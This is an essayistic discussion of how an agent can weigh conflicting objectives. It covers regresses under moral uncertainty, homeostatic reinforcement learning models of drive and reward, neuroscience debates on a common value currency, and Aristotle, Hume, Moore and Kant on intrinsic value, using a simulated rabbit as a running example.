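Another option is to stop one level higher, with a norm that everyone, including people who doubt it, should weigh moral theories by their probabilities. This offers guidance. But if a second-level norm can apply to people who don't accept it, a critic can ask why the correct moral theory couldn't apply to them in the same way at the first level.

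Andrew Sepielli hoped that going up the levels would itself resolve the uncertainty. He suspected that each step would rule out at least one remaining option, so a person with a finite number of options would eventually reach a decision.

Suppose that an agent can take a gamble with an even chance of being worth 0 or 1. It is equally confident in two theories about the value of a gamble. The average theory uses the average of the possible values. The cautious theory takes the point halfway between that average and the worst possible value. At the first level, they value the gamble at 0.5 and 0.25. The agent doesn't know which is right, so it treats these two numbers as equally likely values of the gamble and applies both theories again:

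| Level | Average theory | Cautious theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |
| 3 | 0.3438 | 0.3281 |
| 4 | 0.3359 | 0.3320 |

The gap shrinks to a quarter with each level, and both values approach one third. If the alternative to the gamble is a certain 0.3, the theories disagree at the first level but both favor the gamble from the second level on. The agent can then act without knowing which theory is right. If the alternative is worth exactly one third, the theories disagree at every level, so no finite number of levels rules out either option. Only the limit of the series shows that the two options are equally good.

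A theorem gives general conditions under which the value of every option settles on a single number in this way. It applies to any finite set of options and assumes the following:

- The agent gives some credence to only a finite number of theories, and all of them use the same numerical scale.
- Every theory gives an answer in every case, and small changes in the values it starts from produce only small changes in its answer.
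- The same theory is correct at every level.
- Whenever the theories disagree about an option, its value for the agent lies strictly between their lowest and highest answers.

A second version drops the requirement about small changes and allows the correct theory to vary from level to level, but continues the series beyond all the finite levels. Both versions concern theories about how to choose under uncertainty. They also apply to moral theories if those can be measured on a common scale, which the earlier discussion of comparability showed is a large assumption.

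The requirement of a value strictly between the extremes is important because it rules out theories that never compromise. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent confident in the average theory and 1 per cent confident in a pessimistic theory, on which a gamble is worth only its worst possible value. The agent can take a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of being worth 1 and a 1 per cent chance of being worth 0. Under the pessimistic theory, the gamble's value is 0 at every level. Under the average theory, its value starts at 0.99 and is multiplied by 0.99 at each further level, so by level 917 it is less than 0.0001. Both theories then rank a certain 0.0001 above the gamble, although the agent has only 1 per cent credence in the pessimistic theory.

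If the agent also gives some credence at every level to a theory that uses the best possible value, the values never converge. An agent therefore needs a reason to exclude theories that don't compromise. The theorem shows what follows from excluding them, but not why an agent should exclude them.

### Deciding how to decide

An agent with a single fixed objective can face a regress too, because finding out what serves the objective takes effort. The philosopher Holly Smith and the economist Barton Lipman both took up this problem in 1991, Lipman in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*. Economists sometimes explain an imperfect choice by saying that finding the best action was not worth the effort. But finding the best way to think about a choice also takes effort, so it seems inconsistent to assume that people do that perfectly.

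In one of Lipman's examples, a person can take either $100 or a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The person knows this rule but doesn't know whether the number is prime. They could also try to test the number on a computer, or buy a book of algorithms to help choose a test.

Lipman's model starts with a set of actions and the person's impression of how good each one is. It then adds every procedure the person could use to calculate something before acting. The person may be unsure how much effort these procedures take or how well they work, so the model adds this uncertainty, then further procedures for reducing it, and so on. Lipman asks whether this process ever reaches a fixed point, where another round adds nothing. The model would then include every way of examining the options in it and all of the person's uncertainty about them.

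Going through all the finite levels is not generally enough. A procedure could start with a calculation from the first level, follow it with one from the second, and so on without end. Because it uses calculations from every finite level, it doesn't belong to any one of them. Lipman therefore continues the construction beyond the finite levels and proves that it always eventually reaches a fixed point.

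The proof limits how many aspects of the uncertainty a single calculation can use, though the limit may be a very large infinite number. It also assumes that adding new options does not change the person's impression of the old ones. Lipman takes these impressions as given, and he proves that a fixed point exists without showing how to construct it. The economist has to think through the levels, while the person in the model just picks the option that seems best at the fixed point. Some uncertainty always remains, because no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

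This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency. Economists can assume that people choose what seems best to them, including how much to think, without assuming that they think perfectly. But Lipman stresses that what seems best may be far from correct, so the result doesn't show that people choose well. The result also doesn't help an agent choose between higher-level objectives, because every level of the model uses one measure of how good the options seem, and two rival objectives would supply two.

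### Letting the standards weigh each other

Two rival standards might settle their dispute by assessing each other. The following case is an illustration with invented numbers. According to standard M, M should have a weight of 0.7 and its rival N should have 0.3. According to N, each should have 0.5. If the agent begins by giving M a weight of *m*, it can average the two recommendations, using the current weights:

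new weight of M = 0.7 × *m* + 0.5 × (1 − *m*) = 0.5 + 0.2 × *m*

It can then use the new weight to average them again. The table shows what happens from the two most extreme starting points:

| Round | M starts with all the weight | M starts with none |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.628 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.6256 | 0.624 |

Each round leaves the weight of M only a fifth as far from 0.625 as before, so it approaches 0.625 from any starting point. Suppose M is the rabbit's objective of living long, with an exchange rate of 1, and N is its objective of raising young, with a rate of 2. The combined rate is then 0.625 × 1 + 0.375 × 2 = 1.375, and the rabbit goes to the hedge. It doesn't need a third objective to decide, and the result doesn't depend on which standard it favored at first.

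But the result depends on both standards giving some weight to each other. If each recommends full weight for itself, averaging leaves the starting weights unchanged, so they determine the result. If only M recommends full weight for itself, M ends up with all the weight, even if N recommends just 0.01 for M. A standard can therefore end up with all the weight because it gives its rivals none, which is a poor reason for an agent to follow it.

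It is also unclear where the recommendations would come from. The objective of living as long as possible ranks places to spend the afternoon, but it doesn't imply that it should get 70 per cent of the weight. A programmer could measure how long the rabbit would live if it followed each standard and turn the results into weights, but would have to choose the formula.

The averaging rule also needs a justification. Another rule would average the recommendations once in each round and then give all the weight to the standard with the higher average. Starting from equal weights, the first average is 0.6 for M, so M gets all the weight and keeps it. The same recommendations thus give M a weight of 0.625 under one rule and 1 under the other. Averaging gives each standard influence in proportion to its current weight. That may be a sensible principle, but neither M nor N implies it, and choosing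 it over the other rule is itself a choice between standards. Being stable doesn't justify the weight of 0.625 either, since every weight is stable when both standards recommend only themselves.

### Acting on an unranked standard

An agent cannot stay neutral by waiting until it has ranked its standards, because waiting is one of its options. A rabbit that waits in its burrow for an hour eats nothing and takes no risk, just as it would if it cared only about survival. The lack of a ranking is therefore not a good general reason to wait. Aristotle and Hume both argued that reasons for acting must end somewhere, but that leaves open where an agent may stop.

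An agent can also act on an unranked standard without acting arbitrarily. In Chang's example, someone could save a drowning baby but would get expensive Italian shoes wet. Most people are more certain that they should save the baby than of any principle that ranks morality against self-interest, and they would reject a principle that favored the shoes. Someone who saves the baby without a ranking principle has not argued for the choice, but would not have had equally good reason to let the baby drown.

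The same distinction applies to the programmer who decides what reward the rabbit's arbiter should receive for meeting the wolf. If she picks 0 only because she has to enter some number, her choice is arbitrary. But she may notice that, given Arbi-Q's other rewards, 0 lets one meal make up for one death. If she thinks this is clearly wrong and changes the number to −10, she has a reason for the change, even though she has not derived it from a higher objective, and someone who preferred 0 would have to answer it. She would probably have no such reason to prefer −10 to −11, so that choice would be arbitrary, though it might never affect where the rabbit goes.

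## How does a single intrinsic value decide between the others?

The programmer who changed the penalty for meeting the wolf had a reason for the change, but she still had to choose the number. An intrinsic value would let her calculate it instead. Each local objective's weight would then equal its expected contribution to that value in the current situation.

Suppose all that matters to the rabbit is being alive tomorrow morning. It has to survive an hour of feeding and then a cold night, and its chance of surviving the night depends on what it eats and how well fed it was to begin with. The table gives invented chances, in per cent, for three rabbits:

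| | Well fed | Hungry | Starving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives the night after eating nothing | 99 | 80 | 20 |
| Survives the night after 3 units of food | 99.5 | 95 | 50 |
| Survives the night after 8 units of food | 99.9 | 99 | 90 |
| Alive tomorrow if it stays in the burrow | 99 | 80 | 20 |
| Alive tomorrow if it goes to the hedge | 97.5 | 93.1 | 49 |
| Alive tomorrow if it goes to the meadow | 89.9 | 89.1 | 81 |

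The last three rows show the chance of surviving the hour in each place multiplied by the chance of surviving the night on the food found there. The well-fed rabbit should stay in the burrow, the hungry one should go to the hedge and the starving one to the meadow. To get the same choices from the weighted sum, a programmer would have to pick three different exchange rates, such as a half, one and two points of survival per unit of food. The single value produces all three choices from the facts about each rabbit. Counting the grass in half-units would not change them, because the same meal would still give the same chance of surviving the night.

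In this example, food is a means to survival. An objective can also matter because it is part of what has intrinsic value. If pleasure is the intrinsic value, enjoying a meal is part of a pleasant life rather than a cause of it. An agent can work out how much weight to give a means by investigating its effects. The weight of a part depends on how much of the whole it makes up, so someone must already be able to measure the pleasure of a good meal and a warm bed on the same scale.

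### Pleasure, bodily stability and open options

Pleasure is a natural candidate for the single value because it changes with need. Cool water feels good to someone who is too hot and unpleasant to someone who is shivering, so the weight given to cooling down rises and falls without anyone adjusting it. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) cites a 1971 article by the physiologist Michel Cabanac on the role of pleasure in the body for the related idea that an outcome is rewarding largely because it helps to meet a bodily need.

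However, what gives an animal pleasure doesn't always meet its body's needs. Animals seek out saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories. Keramati and Gutkin treat this as an error, in which the taste leads the animal to overestimate how well the food will meet those needs. It is an error only if the body's needs are what matter, since an agent that valued only pleasure would get what it wanted from the saccharin.

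The paper's own candidate is bodily stability: keeping temperature, blood sugar and similar variables close to their ideal levels. This is closely related to survival but not the same, since a fox can still kill a rabbit whose levels are all ideal.

Another candidate is keeping future options open, which researchers call empowerment. In a world without chance, an agent's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different situations it could bring about within a given number of steps. When outcomes are partly random, it is the most information the agent's actions can carry about the resulting situation.

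A rabbit on a large open grid can stay where it is or move one square in any of four directions at each step. Within two steps it can reach 13 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.7 bits. If it is so weak from hunger that it can move only once, it can reach 5 squares, and its empowerment falls to 2.3 bits. A dead rabbit has only one possible future, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore values both food and safety, even without a reward for either.

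The measure still contains exchange rates. Suppose a meal would restore the weak rabbit's strength, but the rabbit has only a 50 per cent chance of surviving the trip. Going gives it an expected 1.85 bits and staying gives it 2.3, so it stays. If the measure were the number of possible futures rather than the logarithm of that number, with death still counting as one, going would be worth 7 and staying 5, so the rabbit would go. The choice also depends on how many steps ahead the agent looks and how someone divides the world into separate situations. There is also something odd about valuing options for their own sake. A person who saves all their life to keep their options open, but never uses any, seems to have missed the point of having them.

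### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin turned the idea of bodily stability into a formula that a learning agent can use. Each bodily variable has a set point, which is its ideal level. The agent's drive measures how far its whole body is from those set points:

drive = (sum over all variables of |set point − current level|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it, so moving toward the set points is rewarded and moving away from them is punished.

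For a body with two variables, and with *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the values that Dulberg and colleagues used for their simulated animals, the drive is

drive = √(food deficit⁴ + water deficit⁴)

Take an animal that is 6 units short of food and 3 units short of water. It can have either a meal or a drink, and each would cut the relevant deficit by 2:

| | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
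| Meal, which cuts the food deficit from 6 to 4 | 37.1 | 18.4 | 18.8 |
| Drink, which cuts the water deficit from 3 to 1 | 37.1 | 36.0 | 1.1 |

The animal should eat, because its food deficit is larger and the fourth power makes large deficits count for much more than small ones. A very small amount of food is worth (6/3)³, or 8, times as much as the same amount of water. If both deficits were 3, the two would be worth the same.

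Under the same formula, hunger makes food more rewarding and thirst makes it less rewarding. If the animal were 8 units short of food, cutting the deficit by 2 would earn 27.5 instead of 18.8. The meal in the table would earn 20 with no water deficit, but only 11.5 with a water deficit of 6. Keramati and Gutkin compare the effect of thirst with evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behavior and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

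The formula also makes the animal cautious. An animal whose only deficit is 6 units of food gets a reward of 20 from a guaranteed 2 units, but an average of 16 from an even chance of 4 units or nothing. The needs are also bounded, because once the animal reaches a set point, more food increases its drive and gives it a reason to turn to something else. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of food and water has no such point and may go on eating forever.

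All of this looks like a single value at work, but the units still matter. Suppose someone measures water in half-units. The animal's water deficit is now 6, and the same drink cuts it to 2:

| | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal | 50.9 | 39.4 | 11.5 |
| Drink | 50.9 | 36.2 | 14.7 |

The animal should now drink, although nothing in its body has changed. The choice switches once the water figures are about 1.9 times as large as in the first table. So the formula does contain an implicit exchange rate between food and water, set by the choice of unit for each.

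The exponent *n* also affects the exchange rate between food and water. At deficits of 6 and 3, the rate for small amounts is 8 if *n* is 4, but 2 if *n* is 2. If *n* is 1, a unit of food is always worth a unit of water until one of them reaches its set point, and the formula becomes a sum with fixed weights. Keramati and Gutkin treat *n*, *m* and the set points as free parameters. They show that the model fits the patterns above when *n* is greater than *m* and *m* is greater than 1, which rules out some values but leaves infinitely many. They think evolution set the parameters for each species.

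### What the equivalence proof establishes

The main result in Keramati and Gutkin's paper is a proof that seeking reward and keeping the body stable come to the same thing. The proof applies to agents that discount future rewards by a factor *γ* below 1, and it compares paths that start from the same state and end at the set points. For any such path,

discounted total reward = starting drive − (1 − *γ*) × discounted total of later drives

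The starting drive is fixed, so the path with the most reward must also be the path with the least deviation. Three paths with invented numbers and a discount factor of 0.9 illustrate the result:

| Drive at each step | Total reward without discounting | Total reward with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 0 | 10 | 9.8 |
| 10, 8, 0 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 10, 30, 0 | 10 | 7 |

Without discounting, the agent has no reason to avoid the third path, on which its drive triples before it recovers, because the reward it loses by moving away from the set point equals the reward it gains by returning. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that discounting is necessary for bodily stability, which would explain why animals discount. That conclusion depends on their definition of reward as a fall in drive. An agent with a limited lifetime that minimised its total drive would prefer the first path even without discounting.

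The equivalence is useful because it replaces a circular account of motivation, in which animals seek reward and reward is whatever animals seek, with something physiologists can observe. But the proof works for any drive function, so it can't determine the right exchange rate between food and water. An animal that measures water in whole units and one that measures it in half-units would each maximise its own reward and minimise its own measure of deviation, even if one ate and the other drank.

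The model explains how an agent can act on expected contributions instead of present needs. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, rats received a cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowered their body temperature. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats received the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Simulated agents with the drive formula learned the same response. Warming up at the cue temporarily moves the body away from its set point but reduces the total deviation over the following hours.

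An expected contribution can also be wrong. In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The researchers then disconnected that key and introduced a yellow one. Animals that received water in the mouth for pecking the yellow key soon learned to use it, while animals that received the same amount directly into the stomach did not. The water satisfied thirst equally well by either route. Keramati and Gutkin infer that animals judge how much water will reduce their thirst by how it tastes and feels in the mouth. The reward that guides their choices is therefore an estimate of the drop in drive. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) extends the model to the appetite for salt.

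To explain overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus that doesn't depend on drive to the reward for very tasty food. In a simple one-variable version of the model, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point, and the simulated animal settles above its healthy level. The bonus may describe real eaters well, but it means reward no longer comes from bodily stability alone.

### Could survival fix the exchange rates?

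The choice of units would stop mattering if the drive formula measured each deficit by its effect on survival. Suppose the animal in the tables has a 5 per cent chance of dying today, which a meal would cut to 4 per cent and a drink to 3. The drink is then worth twice as much as the meal. Measuring the water deficit in half-units, so that the drink takes it from 6 to 2, doesn't change this, because the drink still lowers the risk of death by the same amount. Unlike a weight set by hand, a weight derived this way depends on facts about what kills animals, so a study of animals could correct a mistake in it.

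But the study would have to specify a period. If the animal can expect rain tomorrow but no more food for weeks, the drink may do more for its chance of surviving the day while the meal does more for its chance of surviving the winter. Expected length of life is one way to combine all these periods into one number, but not the only way. If an animal has to choose between ten more days for certain and a gamble with an even chance of thirty days or none, the gamble gives it the longer expected life, 15 days rather than 10. The certain option gives it the better chance of being alive next week. "Survival" doesn't determine which of these to maximise, so even this value has to be stated more exactly before it can settle the conflict.

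Learning such weights is also a problem, because an animal cannot discover that a body temperature above 45°C is fatal by trying it and adjusting its behavior afterwards. Keramati and Gutkin found that their simulated learner avoids extremes anyway. It started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit in either direction at each step. Whenever it returned to a state, it had already learned that moving further from the set point there was punishing. Over a million steps, it never went more than about 40 units from the set point. Across 100,000 such learners, each taking 1,500 steps, the largest deviation was 61 units. But the learner avoided extremes because its drive formula punished every step toward them. If the formula had treated a dangerous deviation as harmless, the animal would have had no way to learn of the mistake before dying from it.

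Evolution doesn't have this limitation, because it works on many animals and some of them die. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the drive in a state is the negative logarithm of the probability of finding an animal of that species there after long selection, plus a constant. A state that is e times (about 2.7 times) less common than another therefore has one more unit of drive. This would give food and water a shared unit based on something observable. It would measure danger well only if rare states were dangerous and common ones safe. But a large surplus of a harmless nutrient may be rare, and a parasite that shortens an animal's life may be common.

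Keramati and Gutkin also acknowledge that survival may be a means to reproduction, and that some parents sacrifice themselves for their young. If reproduction is the intrinsic value, an exchange rate derived from survival would be wrong for those parents.

### A simulated animal with two needs

Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, tested agents with bounded needs in a more lifelike setting. Their simulated animal had four legs and eight joints, and had to learn both how to walk and what to eat. It needed two imaginary nutrients, red and blue, which it got from colored balls scattered around a walled field. Its reward was the decrease in the squared distance between its nutrient levels and their set points, with small deductions for effort and bad posture. If either level strayed too far, the animal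 died and the episode ended.

The researchers borrowed their test from nutritional biology. When an animal can eat only one food, and that food contains the nutrients in the wrong proportions, it has to eat too much of one, too little of the other, or some of both. Biologists have recorded three patterns of compromise. Take an animal that needs 10 units of each nutrient and has only a food with three units of red for every unit of blue:

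| Pattern | Red eaten | Blue eaten | How the animal compromises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance | 12 | 4 | It gets as near as it can to 10 and 10 |
| Equal distance | 15 | 5 | Its surplus of red equals its shortage of blue |
| No interaction | 30 | 10 | It meets its need for blue and ignores red |

Yoshida and colleagues reproduced all three patterns with the same reward function by changing only the animal's metabolism. The closest-distance pattern appeared when each nutrient ran down separately. The equal-distance pattern appeared when the body could use a surplus of one nutrient to make up for a shortage of the other. When eating red had no effect on the body's red level, the animal ate as though only blue mattered.

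This result is useful for deriving weights because the body can supply an exchange rate. If a surplus unit of red replaces a missing unit of blue, the two are worth the same in that situation, without anyone having to assign them equal value. The researchers chose the conversion rate in the simulation, but in a real animal it would be a fact of chemistry that a biologist could measure.

When the nutrients could not replace each other, the compromise depended on the weights. Yoshida and colleagues kept the first metabolism and gave a deviation in blue 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times the weight of the same deviation in red. As the ratio increased, the animal controlled its red level less closely, and its eating shifted from the closest-distance pattern toward the one that ignores red. At a ratio of 16, the animal in the table would eat about 23 units of red and 7.6 of blue.

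The researchers set these ratios by hand and did not use survival to choose between them. Their figures would be a poor guide to survival anyway, because they average only the animals that survived the test and leave out conditions in which ten or fewer of the twenty survived. The study supports their conclusion that a designer can predict and control how such an agent will compromise, but the designer still needs a reason to prefer one compromise to another.

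### Is there a common currency in the brain?

If people settle conflicts between their objectives by a single measure, neuroscientists might be able to find it in the brain. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, defines a common currency as one continuous scale on which the brain places options of any kind. The scale must record how much better one option is than another, not just which is better. Such a currency would let the brain choose between options, but it need not consist of anything valuable in itself. Prices in dollars let a shopper compare a coat with a dinner, but dollars are not what makes a coat worth having. Sripada defines value by its role in selecting options and leaves open how it relates to felt pleasure.

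Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. Researchers offer people goods, infer from their choices how much each person values them, and look for brain regions whose activity rises and falls with that value. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, combined the results of 206 such studies. Sripada draws on their work for the claim that the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobe, respond more strongly to more valuable goods. The goods that activate these regions include food, money, attractive faces and moral outcomes.

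A stricter test is whether the same brain activity represents value however the option is presented. Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, had people choose between a safe amount and a lottery, which they either saw on a screen or heard described. The front part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked value in both cases. A program trained to read value from brain activity in visual trials could also read it in auditory trials, and vice versa. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) describes a study closer to the question of exchange rates, in which people traded money for the chance to see attractive faces. Activity toward the back of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked the rate at which they were willing to trade.

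Recordings from single neurons support the same conclusion and indicate that value also depends on the state of the body. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) reports that some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, respond to an odor that signals a particular juice. They respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice, as a derived weight should.

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)*, reply that a signal that rises with value may represent something else, because people pay more attention to things they like and prepare to reach for them more vigorously. Researchers also have no independent measure of value. They infer it from choices, which also depend on habit, where a person happened to look and how the researchers phrased the question. Different ways of eliciting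 a person's values give different answers, which would be surprising if the answers all came from one internal scale.

Experiments that interfere with the brain could decide between these interpretations, but their results so far conflict. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites work in which electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex changed choices, and concludes that the values encoded there help cause them. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* also reports that stimulation can bias choice, but describes the effects of damaging or inactivating the region as conflicting. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that choices were unaffected when the medial part of the region was inactivated. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex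 to signal values or make predictions?*, point out that animals can manage without the region when they have already experienced the values involved. They suggest that it represents the structure of a task. This evidence weakens the case that all choices are settled in the orbitofrontal cortex, but it doesn't rule out a common currency somewhere in the brain, since several other regions also carry signals that vary with value.

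Hayden and Niv doubt that most choices need a currency. A person can choose between an orange and a car without calculating the value of either, depending on whether they are thirsty or have somewhere to go. Hayden and Niv suggest that many real choices are like this, between options that meet different needs, and cite Juechems and Summerfield's work on where value comes from in support. When two options are very similar, a person can pick either or repeat an earlier choice.

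This account works well for a thirsty person who has nowhere to be, but it doesn't explain what someone does when they are both thirsty and late. Conflicts between objectives are hardest to settle in cases like this, when both needs are pressing.

Another of their arguments concerns learning algorithms known as policy gradient methods, which never estimate what an action is worth. They store only a tendency to perform each action in each situation. After a run of actions, the algorithm strengthens the tendencies that led to a high total reward and weakens the others. An agent that learns rock, paper, scissors this way ends up playing each move a third of the time, and nobody could work out the value of a move from those fractions.

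Sripada first answers that the learned tendencies do convey something about value, because they show which actions maximise it. This reply is weak by his own definition, since the tendencies need not show how much better those actions are. His second, stronger answer is that the algorithm needs a total reward to determine which tendencies to strengthen, and that total combines food, safety and everything else the agent is learning to obtain. So the common currency operates while the agent learns, even if it plays no part when the agent acts.

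Sripada describes the reward function as giving a weight to each of the agent's basic aims before learning begins. These weights set the exchange rates between the aims, and the learning process applies them. An agent trained in this way may therefore trade food against safety at a definite rate even if no part of it represents that rate when it chooses.

Critics also point to choices that no single fixed scale would produce. Suppose one job candidate has the better personality, another works harder, and people like them about equally. If a third candidate arrives who closely resembles the first, the first loses many supporters and the second loses almost none. Sripada explains this with a model in which attention moves between personality and effort while evidence builds up for each candidate. The two similar candidates share the advantage when attention is on personality, but the hard worker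 alone gains when it is on effort. A common scale can therefore exist in the brain and still produce inconsistent choices. This is a fault in an agent meant to follow one intrinsic value, because the third candidate hasn't changed what the other two would contribute.

Sripada concedes more to the critics about heuristics than about anything else. Heuristics are shortcuts, such as comparing options on the most important feature and stopping if one is clearly better. People who use a shortcut do not add up the value of each option, but he argues that value still helps to explain which shortcut they use. In a study by Lieder and Griffiths that he describes, people learned from experience which strategies gave good results for the time and effort they took. A model based on such learning fitted their choices better than three simpler models. Sripada acknowledges that the evidence is not decisive.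 If he is right, a person can decide most conflicts between food, money and comfort without a common measure, and needs one only to judge how well those decisions turned out.

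## What supports the intrinsic value itself?

An agent with a single intrinsic value can use it to weigh food against safety, as the rabbit did with its chance of being alive tomorrow. But a rabbit that cared only about raising young would weigh them differently, so using survival as the intrinsic value needs a reason. One place to look for it is the argument that reasons for wanting things must stop somewhere. Aristotle and the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume each gave a version of this argument.

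### Two arguments for a stopping point

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, starts from the observation that some pursuits serve others. Bridle-making serves riding, and riding serves military strategy, which aims at victory. With an unstated fourth step added, his argument runs:

1. People choose some things for the sake of something else.
2. If they chose everything for the sake of something else, the series would go on forever.
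3. Their desire would then be "empty and vain".
4. Their desire is not empty and vain.
5. So they choose at least one thing for its own sake.

Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his second *Enquiry*, imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man wants to stay healthy, and he wants health because sickness is painful. If we ask why he hates pain, he can give no reason. He might also say that he needs health for his work, work for money and money for pleasure, and the questions run out there too. Hume draws a further conclusion from this:

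1. The reason for wanting one thing is often that it leads to another.
2. This series cannot go on forever.
3. So something must be desirable on its own account.
4. Reason only discovers facts, such as which means lead to which ends.
5. So people's ultimate ends rest on feeling and not on reason.

Aristotle's third step is plausible for things people want only as means. Suppose a shop issues vouchers that customers can exchange only for other vouchers. Nobody would have a reason to collect them, however many exchanges the shop allowed.

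Neither argument covers circular chains of aims, however. A person has a limited number of aims, so if each aim served another, the chain would eventually return to an earlier one. Hume's man could want health so that he can work, work for the money, and money to pay the doctor who keeps him healthy. Swapping two vouchers back and forth seems as pointless as endlessly swapping them for new ones. But the objection to circles needs its own defence, and some philosophers think certain circles are harmless.

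### Must every chain end in the same place?

Even if every chain of reasons ends somewhere, different chains may end in different places, just as rivers in one country may flow into different seas. To show that all chains share one end, we need a separate premise that rules out a second end.

Without that premise, the original conflict can return. If a rabbit eats for the pleasure of eating and hides in order to survive, both chains end, but the rabbit still has to choose between the meadow and the burrow. Hume's own example has two end points, avoiding pain and gaining pleasure. A man whose well-paid job hurts his back would have to trade one for the other. We might put pain and pleasure on a single scale, but Hume adds that virtue is also desirable on its own account. He avoids the mistake, since he speaks of "ultimate ends" in the plural, but he doesn't provide a single end that could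 settle such conflicts.

Whether Aristotle makes it depends on how we read him. He says that if there is some end that we desire for its own sake, and we desire everything else for the sake of it, then this is the chief good. On one reading, his argument about an endless series supports only the claim that we don't choose everything for the sake of something else, and the single end remains a supposition. A later chapter fits this reading, because he says there that if there are several ends of action, these will be the goods we can achieve.

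He then gives a separate argument for happiness. People choose honour, pleasure, reason and virtue for their own sake, but also because they expect them to bring happiness, and nobody chooses happiness for the sake of anything else. If this is true, happiness does lie behind the other ends. But this claim is about what people want, and it doesn't follow from the impossibility of an endless series.

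Some interpreters take happiness to be an inclusive end, a plan that combines a person's other ends as well as possible. This reading explains why Aristotle says that adding another good cannot improve happiness. It also avoids the fallacy, since health and friendship can both be ends in themselves and parts of one whole. However, it does little to settle a conflict between them. If one job is better for a person's health and another leaves more time for friends, a person who wants the best combination still has to work out which job provides it.

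Korsgaard (1986), in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, points out that the inclusive reading does not fit the end of Aristotle's book. There he ranks contemplation (understanding the world, rather than investigating it) above political life, partly because contemplation leads to nothing further. It would be strange to admire an activity simply for being useless, so Korsgaard suggests that Aristotle is looking for something that would make human life worth choosing in the first place. Given that people are human and need to relax, they may read detective stories for their own sake, but they would not choose to be human in order to read detective stories. Similarly, if a doctor's life were the only good life and doctors cured everyone, there would be no point left in living.

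On this reading, the other ends are real ends, but they have value only if something makes life worthwhile. Aristotle's reasoning requires at least one unconditional end, and he thinks contemplation is the only candidate. The claim that there is only one therefore needs separate support. An unconditional end may also justify the other ends without determining how much each is worth. It could explain why a life with friends and detective stories is worth living, but not how many evenings to spend on each.

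### Why this end and not another?

Even if every chain ended in one place, such as survival, someone could still ask why survival should be the final objective rather than pleasure or raising young. If the answer names a further good, survival is no longer the end of the chain, but without a further good the choice of survival looks arbitrary. Philosophers have responded by appealing to intuition, by treating rational choice as the source of value, and by rejecting the question.

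The English philosopher G. E. Moore took the first way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), he proposed imagining each thing existing "in absolute isolation" and asking whether its existence would be good. Money would fail this test because there would be nothing to buy. Moore thought pleasure could not be the only thing that passes. If it were, a world containing only pleasure would be better than one with slightly less pleasure but also love, knowledge and beauty, which he found absurd.

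The test helps separate what a thing is worth in itself from what it leads to. But as Korsgaard notes, Moore believed that people can know intrinsic value only by intuition and cannot argue for it. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good in itself, can imagine the same two worlds and prefer the one with more pleasure, and Moore has no argument to offer in reply. If Moore's intuition is right, several things are good in themselves, so an agent still has to decide how much knowledge is worth how much pleasure.

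Korsgaard finds the second answer in Immanuel Kant. People regard many of their ends as good, although those ends depend on human needs and desires. Something must make them good, and desire alone cannot, because a desire may itself be bad. On her reading, Kant answers that people regard an end as good when they choose it freely and rationally, so the capacity for rational choice must be the source of its value. A reason for choosing something is sufficient only if every rational being could accept it. Since others can regard their own choices in the same way, a person must also respect their capacity to choose.

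This argument lets us debate what could be a source of value, not just our intuitions. But two of its steps are open to question. First, people who have to regard their choices as conferring value may be mistaken, just as jurors may have to regard their verdict as correct when they give it and still be wrong. Second, conferring something doesn't require having it, since a king can make a man a knight without being one himself.

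Even if both steps succeed, the theory mostly rules out ends rather than ranking them. Spending the evening with a friend and spending it reading can both pass the test, and passing doesn't make either better than the other. Kant does rank some goods, since he holds that happiness is good only if the happy person has a good will. This condition excludes some ends but gives no way to weigh the rest against each other.

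The theory also does little to explain the value of a rabbit's ends, since a rabbit presumably doesn't choose them by reason. In a later manuscript, *Natural History of the Good Selections*, Korsgaard (2025) argues that everything good must be good for someone. If "someone" includes animals, grass could be good for a rabbit that has never reflected on its ends. The rabbit's survival might then be an end point for the rabbit but not for a fox.

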